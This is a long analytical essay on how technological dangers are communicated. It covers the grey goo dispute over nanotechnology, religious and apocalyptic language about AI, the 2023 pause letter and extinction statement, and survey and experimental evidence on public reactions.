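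He ended by telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He had recently spoken to about 700 pupils near Houston and read the best 30 of their essays on "Why I Am a Nanogeek". Almost half of the 30 writers assumed that nanobots could copy themselves, and most expressed deep worry about what such machines would do as they spread.

Thirty selected essays are weak evidence about children in general, and a year after *Prey* was published, it would be hard to tell whose book had frightened them. The charge also does not settle the dispute over chemistry. The New Atlantis (2004) argued that the two men had talked past each other and that Smalley had turned to an emotional appeal when the scientific argument stalled, though it conceded that there was some truth in the appeal.

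Smalley's letter closed the exchange, but Drexler had already answered the complaint behind it in his first letter. He wrote that he had always used the dangers as an argument for vigorous research, and that calming the public with "false claims of impossibility" would fail and expose scientists to a backlash. Nobody has built an assembler or proved that one is impossible, so it is still unclear whether Smalley's claims were false. Experts disagreed at the time. Many participants at a workshop for the British study thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible, according to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003). The astronomer Martin Rees wrote that they would break no known physical law.

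### The correction

In June 2004 Chris Phoenix and Drexler published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" in the journal *Nanotechnology*. They argued that large-scale molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines. A fixed factory that depends on people for materials and instructions could not run away. It would also be simpler and more efficient than a machine that can live in the wild, so nobody would have a practical reason to build the more dangerous machine. This makes an accident much less likely, though someone could still build one on purpose.

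Drexler had described this better design, a desktop factory, in a technical book in 1992, twelve years before the public correction. The correction was then distorted in the same way as the warning. The Institute of Physics announced it under the title *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004). In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) called the scenario an "obsolete distraction", but complained that an Australian newspaper had reported him as saying there was nothing to fear from nanotechnology and, two sentences later, as warning of powerful new weapons. He still thought the weapons were a serious danger.

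The British study, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), was published on 29 July by the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering. It identified many benefits and called for urgent research on the effects of nanoparticles on health and the environment. These very small particles cannot copy themselves, but people might breathe them in. The report recommended that the law treat them as new chemicals, so that they would have to pass safety tests. The Register's *Scientists call for nanotech caution* (2004) covered the study with the line "No grey goo apocalypse likely, but still...". The grey goo story had left out the risk from nanoparticles, which was the one that most needed study in 2004.

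### What the public took in

In *Public perceptions about nanotechnology*, Cobb and Macoubrie (2004) surveyed a representative sample of 1,536 American adults by telephone. More than 80% had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. About 40% expected more benefits than risks, 22% expected more risks, and respondents said they felt hopeful rather than worried. The danger they most wanted to avoid, from a list they were given, was losing their privacy to tiny surveillance devices. They had little trust in business leaders to protect them.

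Little had changed ten years later. *Public Perceptions of Nanotechnology* (2015), a survey by the University of Wisconsin research group SCIMEP, found that 74% of respondents were uninformed about the subject and 59% thought it was not an important issue. These surveys therefore do not support Smalley's fear that talk of goo would turn the public against the whole field, although they cannot show how people would have reacted if they had paid attention.

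Earlier polls had found that the few people who knew about nanotechnology liked it more, and some researchers expected support to grow as knowledge spread. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (Kahan et al., 2009) tested this expectation in an experiment with more than 1,800 Americans. Some participants received a short, balanced account of possible benefits and risks, and the others received no information. The account divided people by their values and did not make them more favourable overall. Those who favoured individual enterprise and respected established authority came to see the benefits as larger, while those who cared more about equality and collective responsibility came to see the risks as larger. Among participants who received no information, the two groups hardly differed.

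The experiment also suggests why the polls had misled people. Those who like new technology are more likely to read about it, so their approval may have come before their knowledge. Even a fair account of the evidence can divide readers, which is awkward for anyone writing a warning but no reason to hide the risks. Michael Cobb later surveyed Americans about using nanotechnology to enhance human abilities. NC State reported that mentioning risks as well as benefits raised support among people who had already heard of the technology and lowered it only slightly among those who had not.

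## Religious and mythic language about AI

People who talk about artificial intelligence (AI) more often borrow old images than invent new ones like grey goo. They have called AI a god, a demon and a genie, and described its arrival as the end of the world. Some mean this literally, some are drawing a comparison, and others are mocking people who talk this way. A word like "godlike" doesn't prove fearmongering, because an accurate warning can contain it. But it can imply claims the speaker hasn't defended, such as that nothing could stop the machine.

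### Gods, demons, the rapture, the Antichrist and magic

In April 2023 the Financial Times published *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, an essay by Ian Hogarth, an investor who had backed more than 50 AI start-ups. Hogarth (2023) thought that the abbreviation AGI, for artificial general intelligence, failed to convey the enormity of such a machine. By "God-like AI" he meant a superintelligent computer that develops by itself, understands its surroundings without supervision and can transform the world. He said that nobody had built one yet and that it was very hard to predict when anybody would. He used "God-like" as a metaphor for great power, but did not define that power as unlimited.

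Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate known for his work on neural networks, told the news agency AP (2025), "It really is godlike." He used the word without professing a faith, and in the same article he predicted that machines able to think for themselves would weaken the belief that God made people in his own image.

Others use the comparison as a criticism. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said on a podcast in 2024 that people who talk of building "this one true AI" almost seem to think they are creating God. He was promoting his own company's AI at the time. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, told AP that some companies were engaged in a "pseudoreligious pursuit" of an alternative God. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, whom Hogarth quotes, advised engineers, "Don't attempt to build a God," and asked them to build systems with a well-defined purpose instead.

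On 24 October 2014, after an interview at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, an audience member asked Elon Musk about AI. According to Silicon Republic, Musk answered that if he had to guess at our biggest existential threat (a threat to humanity's survival), it was "probably that", and that he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight. In a line that became famous, he said, "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon". *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* (Kedmey, 2014) reports that he went on to describe the man in such stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon, but fails.

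Musk's comparison was therefore about overconfidence, and he hedged it. The headline of HotHardware's *Could It Be SATAN?!* mentioned both Satan and the demon. Anyone who read only the headline would not have seen his "probably" or his request for oversight.

A later monster began as a joke among Twitter users, who drew a shoggoth, a tentacled creature from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, wearing a smiley-face mask. Hogarth used the picture to explain that a chatbot's friendly manner covers a system that nobody fully understands. That is a factual claim about the limits of research, but the tentacles also suggest malice, which would need separate evidence.

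Ray Kurzweil's forecasts are closer to a promise of salvation. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicted a moment called the Singularity, when people would merge with machines. He told AP that by 2045 we would have "multiplied our own intelligence a millionfold", and he has long expected technology to let people live indefinitely. He means these predictions literally. When AP's reporter asked whether AI was his religion, he eventually said yes.

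Mockers call this "the rapture of the nerds", after the belief of some evangelical Christians that God will carry the faithful up to heaven. A character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) makes a version of the joke, and Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross used it as the title of a comic novel in 2012. Tegmark made a similar point seriously when he told AP that the scientific case for ideas like Kurzweil's is no stronger than the case for a religious afterlife.

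Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, comes closest to using religious language literally. In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a deceiver who gains power before Christ returns. Thiel gave four private lectures on the subject in San Francisco in autumn 2025. In the first, on 15 September, he said that this century's Antichrist is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone "like Greta or Eliezer". He meant the climate activist Greta Thunberg and the AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky, according to AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025), which drew on the Washington Post's account of leaked recordings.

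Thiel has since set out the idea in two essays, written with Sam Wolfe, for the religious journal First Things. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the essays borrow from a 1900 story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, in which the Antichrist is an admired humanitarian who promises peace. Thiel's Antichrist would win power by offering to protect everyone from existential risks through worldwide regulation. Activists and AI safety researchers would unknowingly serve as his "legionnaires".

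*EA as Antichrist*, a post on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), reconstructs the part of this argument that needs no theology. In that reconstruction, people fight over limited resources when there is no economic growth, and AI is the only technology likely to bring much growth soon, so we should accept more risk from AI than we otherwise would. An economist could examine each of these steps, but not the claim that a regulator is preparing the way for the Antichrist.

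Thiel is raising his own alarm, about a single world government, and it needs the same tests as any other warning. One of his reasons is that nobody else is talking about the Antichrist, which for most of Christian history "would have seemed a clear sign of his ...". This treats other people's lack of concern as evidence for the warning, so their lack of concern could never count against it.

Magic is the mildest of these comparisons. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the Financial Times in November 2023 that his company's product was "magic intelligence in the sky". He was making a sales pitch and did not mean it literally, but the phrase left out what makes the product work, including the data centres, the electricity and the text that people wrote.

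### What makes a story apocalyptic

Scholars of religion use "apocalyptic" more narrowly than most people do. The Greek word *apokalypsis* means revelation. Jewish and Christian writers produced the ancient apocalypses between the second century BCE and the first century CE, under Greek and then Roman rule. They wrote to encourage believers by revealing that God would soon replace this world with a better one. Domenico Agostini, who studies these texts, told AP that the word was not negative in the ancient world.

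Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion and technology, found the same structure in popular books about robots and AI, including Kurzweil's, and called it "Apocalyptic AI" in a 2010 book of that name. By his definition, people who think this way divide the world into two opposed sides, such as good and evil, and feel alienated because the wrong side seems to be winning. They expect a completely new world that will end the division, and purified bodies to live in there. In the AI version, the enemies are ignorance and death, and people escape them by moving their minds into machines.

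By this definition, a warning that AI will kill everybody is not apocalyptic if it promises nothing afterwards. Geraci, in *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement*, says the same of Hollywood disaster films. He would call them "eschatological", meaning that they deal with the end of the world but not with the new one that is supposed to follow. Kurzweil's cheerful forecasts fit the definition of "apocalyptic" much better.

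The prophets of the Hebrew Bible warned their communities of disaster, told them what to do about it and offered hope, and they had authority because they spoke for God. Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh (2026) argue in *Prophetic memory* that people such as Altman, Hinton and the historian Yuval Noah Harari now draw on that remembered pattern, mostly without intending to. *Prophetic memory* compares Harari's warning that AI could extinguish "the light of consciousness itself" with a passage in which Jeremiah looks to the heavens and finds no light there.

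The comparison with prophets is interesting, but the method makes likenesses easy to find. Lagerkvist and colleagues looked for material that combined AI with apocalypse or doomsday, and they say their collection isn't comprehensive. They also count very ordinary phrases. In September 2022, Altman said that "we'll see in the coming years" a serious challenge to Google's search engine, and they connect this with two Hebrew titles for a prophet that come from verbs of seeing. They admit that the phrase may sound commonplace, but reply that what matters is who says it. Harari denies being a prophet, but they point out that the prophet Amos denied it too. If a denial also counts as prophetic behaviour, it is hard to see what would count against the comparison.

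Beth Singler, an anthropologist whom Lagerkvist and colleagues quote, wrote in 2017 that religious language "runs wild" both in the AI industry and in news reports about it. She later studied tweets by people who said an algorithm had "blessed" them, for instance by showing their work to a large audience. Parody and belief often blurred together in these tweets, so someone who uses a religious phrase may not be a believer.

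### How the words can mislead

Apocalyptic stories have a fixed ending, and borrowing from them can make a future look inevitable. Readers who think that superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human minds) is coming whatever anyone does have no reason to ask whether companies should build it. But some religious images suggest that people have a choice, since a demon has to be summoned by someone who could decide not to. The biblical prophets taught that a community's future depended on whether it changed its ways, so their warnings were conditional, like John Koskinen's about the year 2000 bug. Hinton's warning is also conditional, because he told AP that he wants the public to press politicians to act, which would be pointless if the outcome were settled.

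The word "god" can also suggest unlimited power. In 2017 the Go champion Ke Jie lost to a program made by the AI company DeepMind and said it had become "like a god of Go", meaning that it was unbeatable at a board game. Hogarth's machine would do far more, but it would still need electricity, materials and time, just as the grey goo replicators would have needed food and room. A machine could kill a great many people without being all-powerful. Still, writers who call a "godlike" machine unstoppable without explaining why leave out the part of the argument that most needs evidence.

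Religious language can give people a prophet's authority, which they may not have earned and their listeners cannot easily check. Journalists call Hinton the "Godfather of AI", and AP's own story compared him to "a modern-day prophet". His knowledge of neural networks is a good reason to listen when he explains how they behave, but a weaker reason to trust his expectations about governments or the economy. Tegmark described the heads of the four big American AI companies as prophets with four versions of one gospel, in which AI is so dangerous that "I have to do it and nobody else". Geraci pointed out to AP that Altman now has a financial incentive to say that AGI is near.

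Lagerkvist and colleagues list three signs of a false prophet in the Hebrew Bible: the prophet spoke for the wrong god, spoke without being sent, or made predictions that failed. Only the last is much use with AI. We can check a forecaster's smaller predictions long before the largest one is due, so Lagerkvist and colleagues are too pessimistic in concluding that we will recognise the true AI prophets only once their predictions come true. In the interview of September 2022, Altman also said that experts were wrong to think language models would never add to scientific knowledge. The models have since produced new mathematics, so he was right. In 2016 he had predicted that hardware able to replicate his brain would exist in about thirteen years, which we cannot check until 2029.

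Talk of gods can also hide the fact that companies choose what to build and when to release it, and that governments choose whether to intervene. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* makes fun of insiders who lost sight of this. They were arrogant enough to think they might build "a god-machine" and remake the world as a paradise, but they thought it delusional to try to persuade enough people to stop building dangerous AI. Hogarth shows that talk of gods doesn't have to have this effect, since his main complaint was that a small group of private companies was deciding for everyone without democratic oversight.

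Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who helped to develop virtual reality, has long objected to treating machines as deities or even as creatures. In *The Myth of AI* (2014), published on the website Edge, he argued that technical people who had rejected traditional religion were recreating its superstitions. His main example was automatic translation. Translation programs depend on a vast number of translations made by people, and they keep needing new ones because language changes. Lanier argued that if we describe such a program as a mind, we forget the translators, and not paying them then seems natural. In a 2023 essay for the New Yorker, he suggested thinking of AI as a form of collaboration between people.

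This is a strong argument about credit and money, but it does less to settle whether AI is dangerous. A program assembled from the work of millions of people could still do serious harm, whether or not anyone calls it a god.

### Does the resemblance count against the warnings?

Some critics go further and treat the resemblance to religion as a reason to discount the warnings. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) describes six stages that most stories about a catastrophic end share. In these stories, the world is in a bad state, a prophecy warns of what is coming, and a time of troubles begins. Humanity then comes close to destruction, something saves it at the last moment, and a perfect age follows.

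Thelot fits AI into each stage. In this telling, human bodies are weak and mortal, and technology is supposed to free us from them. People lose their jobs as the machines arrive. A superintelligence with the wrong goals threatens to end humanity, but a few researchers work out how to give it the right ones, and an age of abundance begins. Thelot concludes that these similarities make the warnings "of less concern in the making of policy" and more interesting as expressions of ancient anxieties.

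The conclusion doesn't follow, as one of Thelot's own examples shows. To illustrate the rescue stage in a story without a god, Thelot mentions scientists who work out how to divert an asteroid. If astronomers found a real asteroid on course for the Earth, their announcement would fit the pattern very well, with a prophecy, a threat to human survival and a few experts who might save us. The asteroid would still be coming, and to find out whether it would hit, we would have to check the calculation of its orbit. In the same way, to find out whether AI could cause a catastrophe, we have to look at the evidence about AI.

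Thelot's story also fits the AI debate imperfectly. The promise of escape from the body comes from optimists such as Kurzweil, while the fear of extinction comes largely from people who think the optimists are reckless. Some people, including Altman, have both promised wonders and warned of disaster, but a researcher who expects a catastrophe and no paradise believes only part of the story.

The record of past predictions is a better argument for doubt. Thelot cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 claims about when the world would end. The world has not ended, so it is fair to demand good evidence from the next person who names a date. But the list could never include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to add it. Most of the claims also came from religious belief, so their failure is weak evidence about forecasts based on the behaviour of machines that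 researchers can test. It is more useful to ask how much of the case for AI extinction rests on such tests, and how much on speculation, than whether it sounds like the Book of Revelation.

Calling a warning religious can also mislead people, because it draws attention to what sort of person would say such a thing and away from whether it is true. The word "technopanic" has much the same effect. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, told AP that people who fear AI are influenced by the science fiction of their youth, and compared their thinking to the kind that draws people into cults. That may be true of some of them, but it is a theory about why they hold the belief, and a belief that came from science fiction can still be accurate.

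Thiel's language has a similar effect, though he uses it as a believer. Lichtenberg accepts that Thiel's theology may be sincere, but observes that his Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate him, and that the idea ends debate. Anyone who sees supporters of AI regulation as legionnaires of the Antichrist cannot discuss with them in good faith whether a particular rule is well designed.

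### What the words do to an audience

Critics of religious language about AI assume that it changes what people believe. In the closest experiment, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) instead tested anthropomorphic language, which describes a machine as having human traits. Between January and May 2026, they recruited Americans online and gave each of them seven or eight pages of articles to read. Some read about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and others read about the systems that recommend videos and products.

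Each set of articles came in two versions. One said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other replaced this with "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading. After the researchers excluded anyone who did badly on a reading test, 815 people remained, including a fifth group that read about AI's dangers.

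The human-like wording made little difference. The researchers used 13 measures, covering topics such as blame for harm, loss of human control, the replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 measures and was inconclusive on the other, which asked whether AI would match human teachers. They caution that small effects could still build up over years of reading.

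The fifth group, of 97 people, read extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. Afterwards they had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make AI safe. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which measure how strong the evidence is that opinions changed but not how much they changed. A Bayes factor of 10 means the results are ten times as likely if opinions changed as if they did not. The factor was about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing.

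Opinions on blame and on the replacement of workers hardly changed. The result was inconclusive for opinions on whether humans might lose control of AI, which is one of the main fears in writing about AI catastrophe. The evidence from this group is weaker than the rest because the researchers compared its members only with their own earlier answers, and some may have guessed what the researchers expected. The questions about safety testing also differed before and after, and everyone received them in the same order, so the questions may have caused part of the change.

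Hou and colleagues did not test religious words. They suggest that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. If so, adding "godlike" to an article about extinction might have little effect. But almost everyone would notice "Antichrist", while words like "think" are so common in writing about computers that readers may overlook them. Readers may also take a word like "Antichrist" as a sign of which side they are supposed to be on. In the nanotechnology experiment by Kahan and colleagues, even a balanced account divided people according to their values.

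*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence about which comparisons people choose for themselves. It covers nearly 12,000 answers from Americans asked between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the sentence "AI is like...", sorted into 20 main groups. The largest groups were tools and brains, with about 10% each. Gods accounted for about 1% (141 answers), and characters from folklore, including fairy godmothers and devils, for slightly less. Another 4% compared AI to genies, wizards or fortune-tellers. Together, these supernatural comparisons made up about 6% of answers.

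People mostly had in mind a being that knows a great deal and can grant wishes, and few of their answers were about the end of the world. One person wrote that AI is like a god because "It knows everything". Comparisons with a god became more common over the period, and the people who made them tended to trust AI more and to be readier to use it, even after the researchers allowed for age, sex, race and how much people already used AI. The study can't show whether people trust AI because they think of it as a god or choose a flattering comparison because they already trust it. Anyone who worries that divine language frightens the public should also consider that it might make people too trusting.

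Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel reported in the Journal of Marketing in 2025 that people who know less about AI are more willing to use it. These people were more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe at what it could do. Their willingness was not explained by thinking it more capable or less dangerous. Mustafa Karataş and Keisha Cutright reported in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2023 that people were more willing to accept recommendations from AI after thinking about God. They attributed this to thoughts of God making people feel small and reminding them that humans make mistakes.

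None of these four studies varied the religious words in a warning and measured the effect. A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give some people Hogarth's essay as he wrote it and others a version with "God-like" replaced by "superintelligent", then ask both groups how likely a disaster is, whether anyone could prevent it, and how much they trust the people building AI. Without such results, we can only guess whether "godlike" frightens readers or does any harm.

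## The 2023 extinction statement and the charge of distraction

The best-known AI warning of 2023 was a single 22-word sentence in which hundreds of researchers and executives called for action against the risk of human extinction from AI. Critics accused them of fearmongering and of drawing concern away from harms that AI was already causing. Researchers call the second accusation the distraction hypothesis, and two of them have tested part of it.

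### The pause letter

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated eight days later, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tegmark is president of the institute, a non-profit that works on threats to human survival. The letter proposed that the laboratories and independent experts use the pause to write common safety rules, and that outside auditors check that everyone followed them. It called on governments to impose the pause if the companies did not stop soon. It also called for new regulators, marks to identify AI-generated material, and legal liability for harm caused by AI.

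Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter after consulting the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organisations. Everyone else who signed first heard of it when the institute asked them to sign, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Somebody shared the letter early, and pranksters added false names to the list of signatories. Elon Musk did sign, and his foundation was a major donor to the institute, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

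The letter phrased its most serious fears as questions, such as whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization". A question cannot turn out to be false, and this one does not indicate how likely the loss of control is.

Many early signatories did not share those fears. In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) report emailing 143 of them for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and hearing back from 37. Almost none of the 37 had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect an apocalypse. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". The respondents signed because they thought companies were moving too fast, and they wanted developers, regulators and the public to notice. Their worries included misinformation, lost jobs and the concentration of power. The 37 may not be typical, but they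 were among the first experts to sign, and experts' names gave the letter its authority.

The signatures are therefore poor evidence that experts expected a catastrophe. Signing a warning of disaster to attract attention, without expecting a disaster, also comes close to fearmongering. Benjamin Rosman, a signatory who studies robotics, defended the practice by saying that nobody agrees with everything in such a document and that on average it matched his beliefs. That is a fair way to decide whether to sign a petition, but readers saw a long list of experts under the whole text and could not tell which lines each of them believed.

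No leading laboratory announced a pause. Peter Reiner, another signatory, thought the letter had given companies a justification for being cautious and that they had probably slowed down, though he admitted it was impossible to know.

### Twenty-two words

Signatories of the extinction statement had to agree to much less. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. Its only claim is that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other risks on that scale. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had initiated the statement.

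More than 350 people had signed by then, as Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. They included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, had not signed. This time the organisers confirmed every signature by email or personal contact.

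Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose that they had kept the statement short so that experts who disagreed about the dangers and remedies could all sign it, and that a list of 30 possible measures would have diluted the message. He also wanted people who had worried in private to say so in public. Krueger recalled that for most of his career extinction had been a taboo subject among AI researchers, who feared for their jobs if they raised it. Hinton's and Bengio's signatures made the taboo much harder to sustain.

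The statement names the harm clearly but gives no probability, date or account of how AI would kill everyone. It calls only for "priority", which could mean a research grant or a worldwide ban. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 2% and someone who put it at 90% could both sign, and researchers' estimates do vary that widely.

Krueger's testimony to the committee gave a fuller warning. He said that superintelligence was about five years away if nobody acted, that nobody knew how to control it, and that it might take the resources people need to survive and use them for its own goals. He wanted an international pause, and was willing to get rid of the most advanced AI chips and the factories that make them if no cheaper method would work. His listeners could dispute each of these claims, and in a few years they will be able to check whether his timeline was right. The heads of three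 AI companies seem very unlikely to sign such a warning.

The statement was so short that other people had to explain it, and its organisers were the first to exaggerate it. The Center for AI Safety headlined its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) "Top AI Scientists Warn: Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories had said that reducing the risk deserved priority alongside nuclear war, not that the two risks were the same size. The release also cited a poll in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatened humanity's future. That April, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had estimated that 66% of Americans thought extinction from AI "not at all likely". The two polls asked different questions, and the release used the more alarming result.

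The public mostly agreed with the statement but did not become much more afraid. Rethink Priorities polled 2,407 American adults online on 2 and 3 June and found that 59% agreed with it and 26% disagreed. About 68% worried about AI only a little or not at all in daily life, compared with 71% in April. When asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, half said 15% or less. The most common answer was about 1%, but some very high answers raised the average to 26%. Like the signatories, people could agree with the statement while holding very different estimates of the risk. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that many of those who disagreed thought other threats were more imminent, and that 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction.

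### The critics' case

The pause letter cited a well-known paper on the harms of language models as evidence of AI's risks. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who wrote that paper, objected within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They listed harms that companies were already causing: taking artists' work without payment, exploiting workers, flooding the world with synthetic media that reproduces prejudice, and concentrating power in a few hands. They also argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" shifts responsibility from the companies to the machines.

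Gebru and colleagues claimed the letter addressed none of these harms. This was partly unfair, since the letter asked whether machines should flood our information channels with propaganda, and it objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". But it did not mention the artists or the exploited workers.

On the day the extinction statement was released, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that a global priority must be urgent as well as important. They argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. If the signatories thought the danger was further off and depended on some unforeseeable scientific advance, harms already happening should come first. The three writers also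 argued that people would use AI to do the same kinds of damage long before any machine went rogue.

The first half of this argument counts against the executives, who signed the statement and kept building AI. The second half is weaker, because a distant danger can be urgent if preparing for it takes a long time. It also relies on a forecast that the danger is distant.

The journal *Nature* joined the critics in June 2023 with an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The editorial compared such talk to a magician's sleight of hand and argued that portraying AI as an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation.

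Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made this argument in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American. They cited wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care as present harms. They thought corporate laboratories were using pseudoscientific reports to direct regulators towards imaginary dangers, and they considered "existential risk" a fearmongering term.

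Hanna and Bender had good evidence for the harms on their list. But their dismissal of extinction as a fantasy relied on the claim that language models cannot reason and that they work like enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toys that give stock answers to any question. They complained, fairly in 2023, that nobody could test whether GPT-4 solved problems missing from its training data, because OpenAI kept the data secret. Since then, models have proved new mathematical results, which cannot have been in any training data. This removes one of their main reasons for ruling out that AI will escape control, though it doesn't show that it will.

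The charge that talk of extinction serves the companies does not apply equally to everyone who signed. A reader commenting on *Statement on AI Extinction*, a forum post announcing the statement, pointed out that most signatories were academics without an AI product to sell. The same reader conceded that professors might also prefer a remote danger to one that would require them to change their own work.

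The critics also disagreed about how the companies would benefit. *Nature* argued that talk of doom weakened the case for regulation, while Lazar and colleagues thought it would lead to regulation that entrenched the largest firms. Both could be true if companies faced weak rules on the products they already sold and strict licensing that kept out competitors. Roose reported that Altman had supported licences for makers of the largest models.

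### Does a small chance deserve public attention?

Price wrote "Big bang, low bar" largely in answer to *Nature*. Price argues that even a small chance of extinction deserves attention, so anyone who wants to set the subject aside must be almost certain that it won't happen. Price thought *Nature* could not have had the expertise to be that certain when scientists of Russell's standing were worried, and called its dismissal "little short of reckless".

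Price suggests commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in every 10 million flights, as a guide to how safe AI should be. The comparison shows how low the acceptable risk might be, but it is hard to apply because airlines learn from millions of flights and nobody can say what would count as one flight for AI.

Price does show that *Nature* used the word "fearmongering" too freely. A scientist who had good reason to put the chance of extinction at a few per cent could sign the statement without exaggerating. But this doesn't settle how much attention the subject deserves, or whether it draws attention away from something else.

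Price sees no need to choose, because regulators have to deal with both kinds of risk and early decisions about a technology limit later ones. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, also wanted people to discuss both. The Future of Life Institute had said in March that the two were not "mutually exclusive". In October of that year, it published a joint letter with the campaign group Encode Justice on policies for current and future harms.

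But time and attention are limited, as Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* pointed out. People also take cues from one another about what to notice, so public discussion tends to settle on a few subjects. This gives the distraction hypothesis a plausible mechanism. The essay's main worry was that discussion of AI extinction would crowd out discussion of problems outside AI, such as climate change and pandemics.

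### Three experiments on distraction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested whether reading about extinction makes people less concerned about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi registered their predictions in advance and ran the experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The February experiment had 3,000 American participants, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans.

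In each experiment, one group read five headlines with short introductions about existential threats from AI. A second group read five about present harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years, and how great their impact would be.

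The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines compared with no headlines. A dash marks a measure that the study did not use.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

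The extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Five of the six figures in the other three rows are positive, whereas they should be negative if the headlines had distracted people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions, and with so many tests a few results will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only the two effects on catastrophe and the rise of 0.18 remained clearly significant.

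In Study 3, every group, including the one that had just read about extinction, rated present harms above existential ones for both capability and likelihood. People rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally.

The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 is awkward because the distraction hypothesis predicts it. After reading about extinction, people thought present harms would matter less if they occurred. Before the correction, a fall this large would have been very unlikely by chance. After the correction, its P value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect) was 0.051, just above the usual limit of 0.05.

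Hoes and Gilardi ran Study 3 partly to check their earlier results, and the fall did not reappear. Study 3 deserves more weight because it had more participants and they rated every statement, while those in Study 2 rated one from each category. But half of Study 2's participants were British and all of Study 3's were American, so Study 3 does not rule out an effect that occurs only in Britain. The fall may also reflect a change in how people used the scale. Someone who has just read about the end of humanity may give a biased hiring program a lower score, even if they would oppose it just as firmly.

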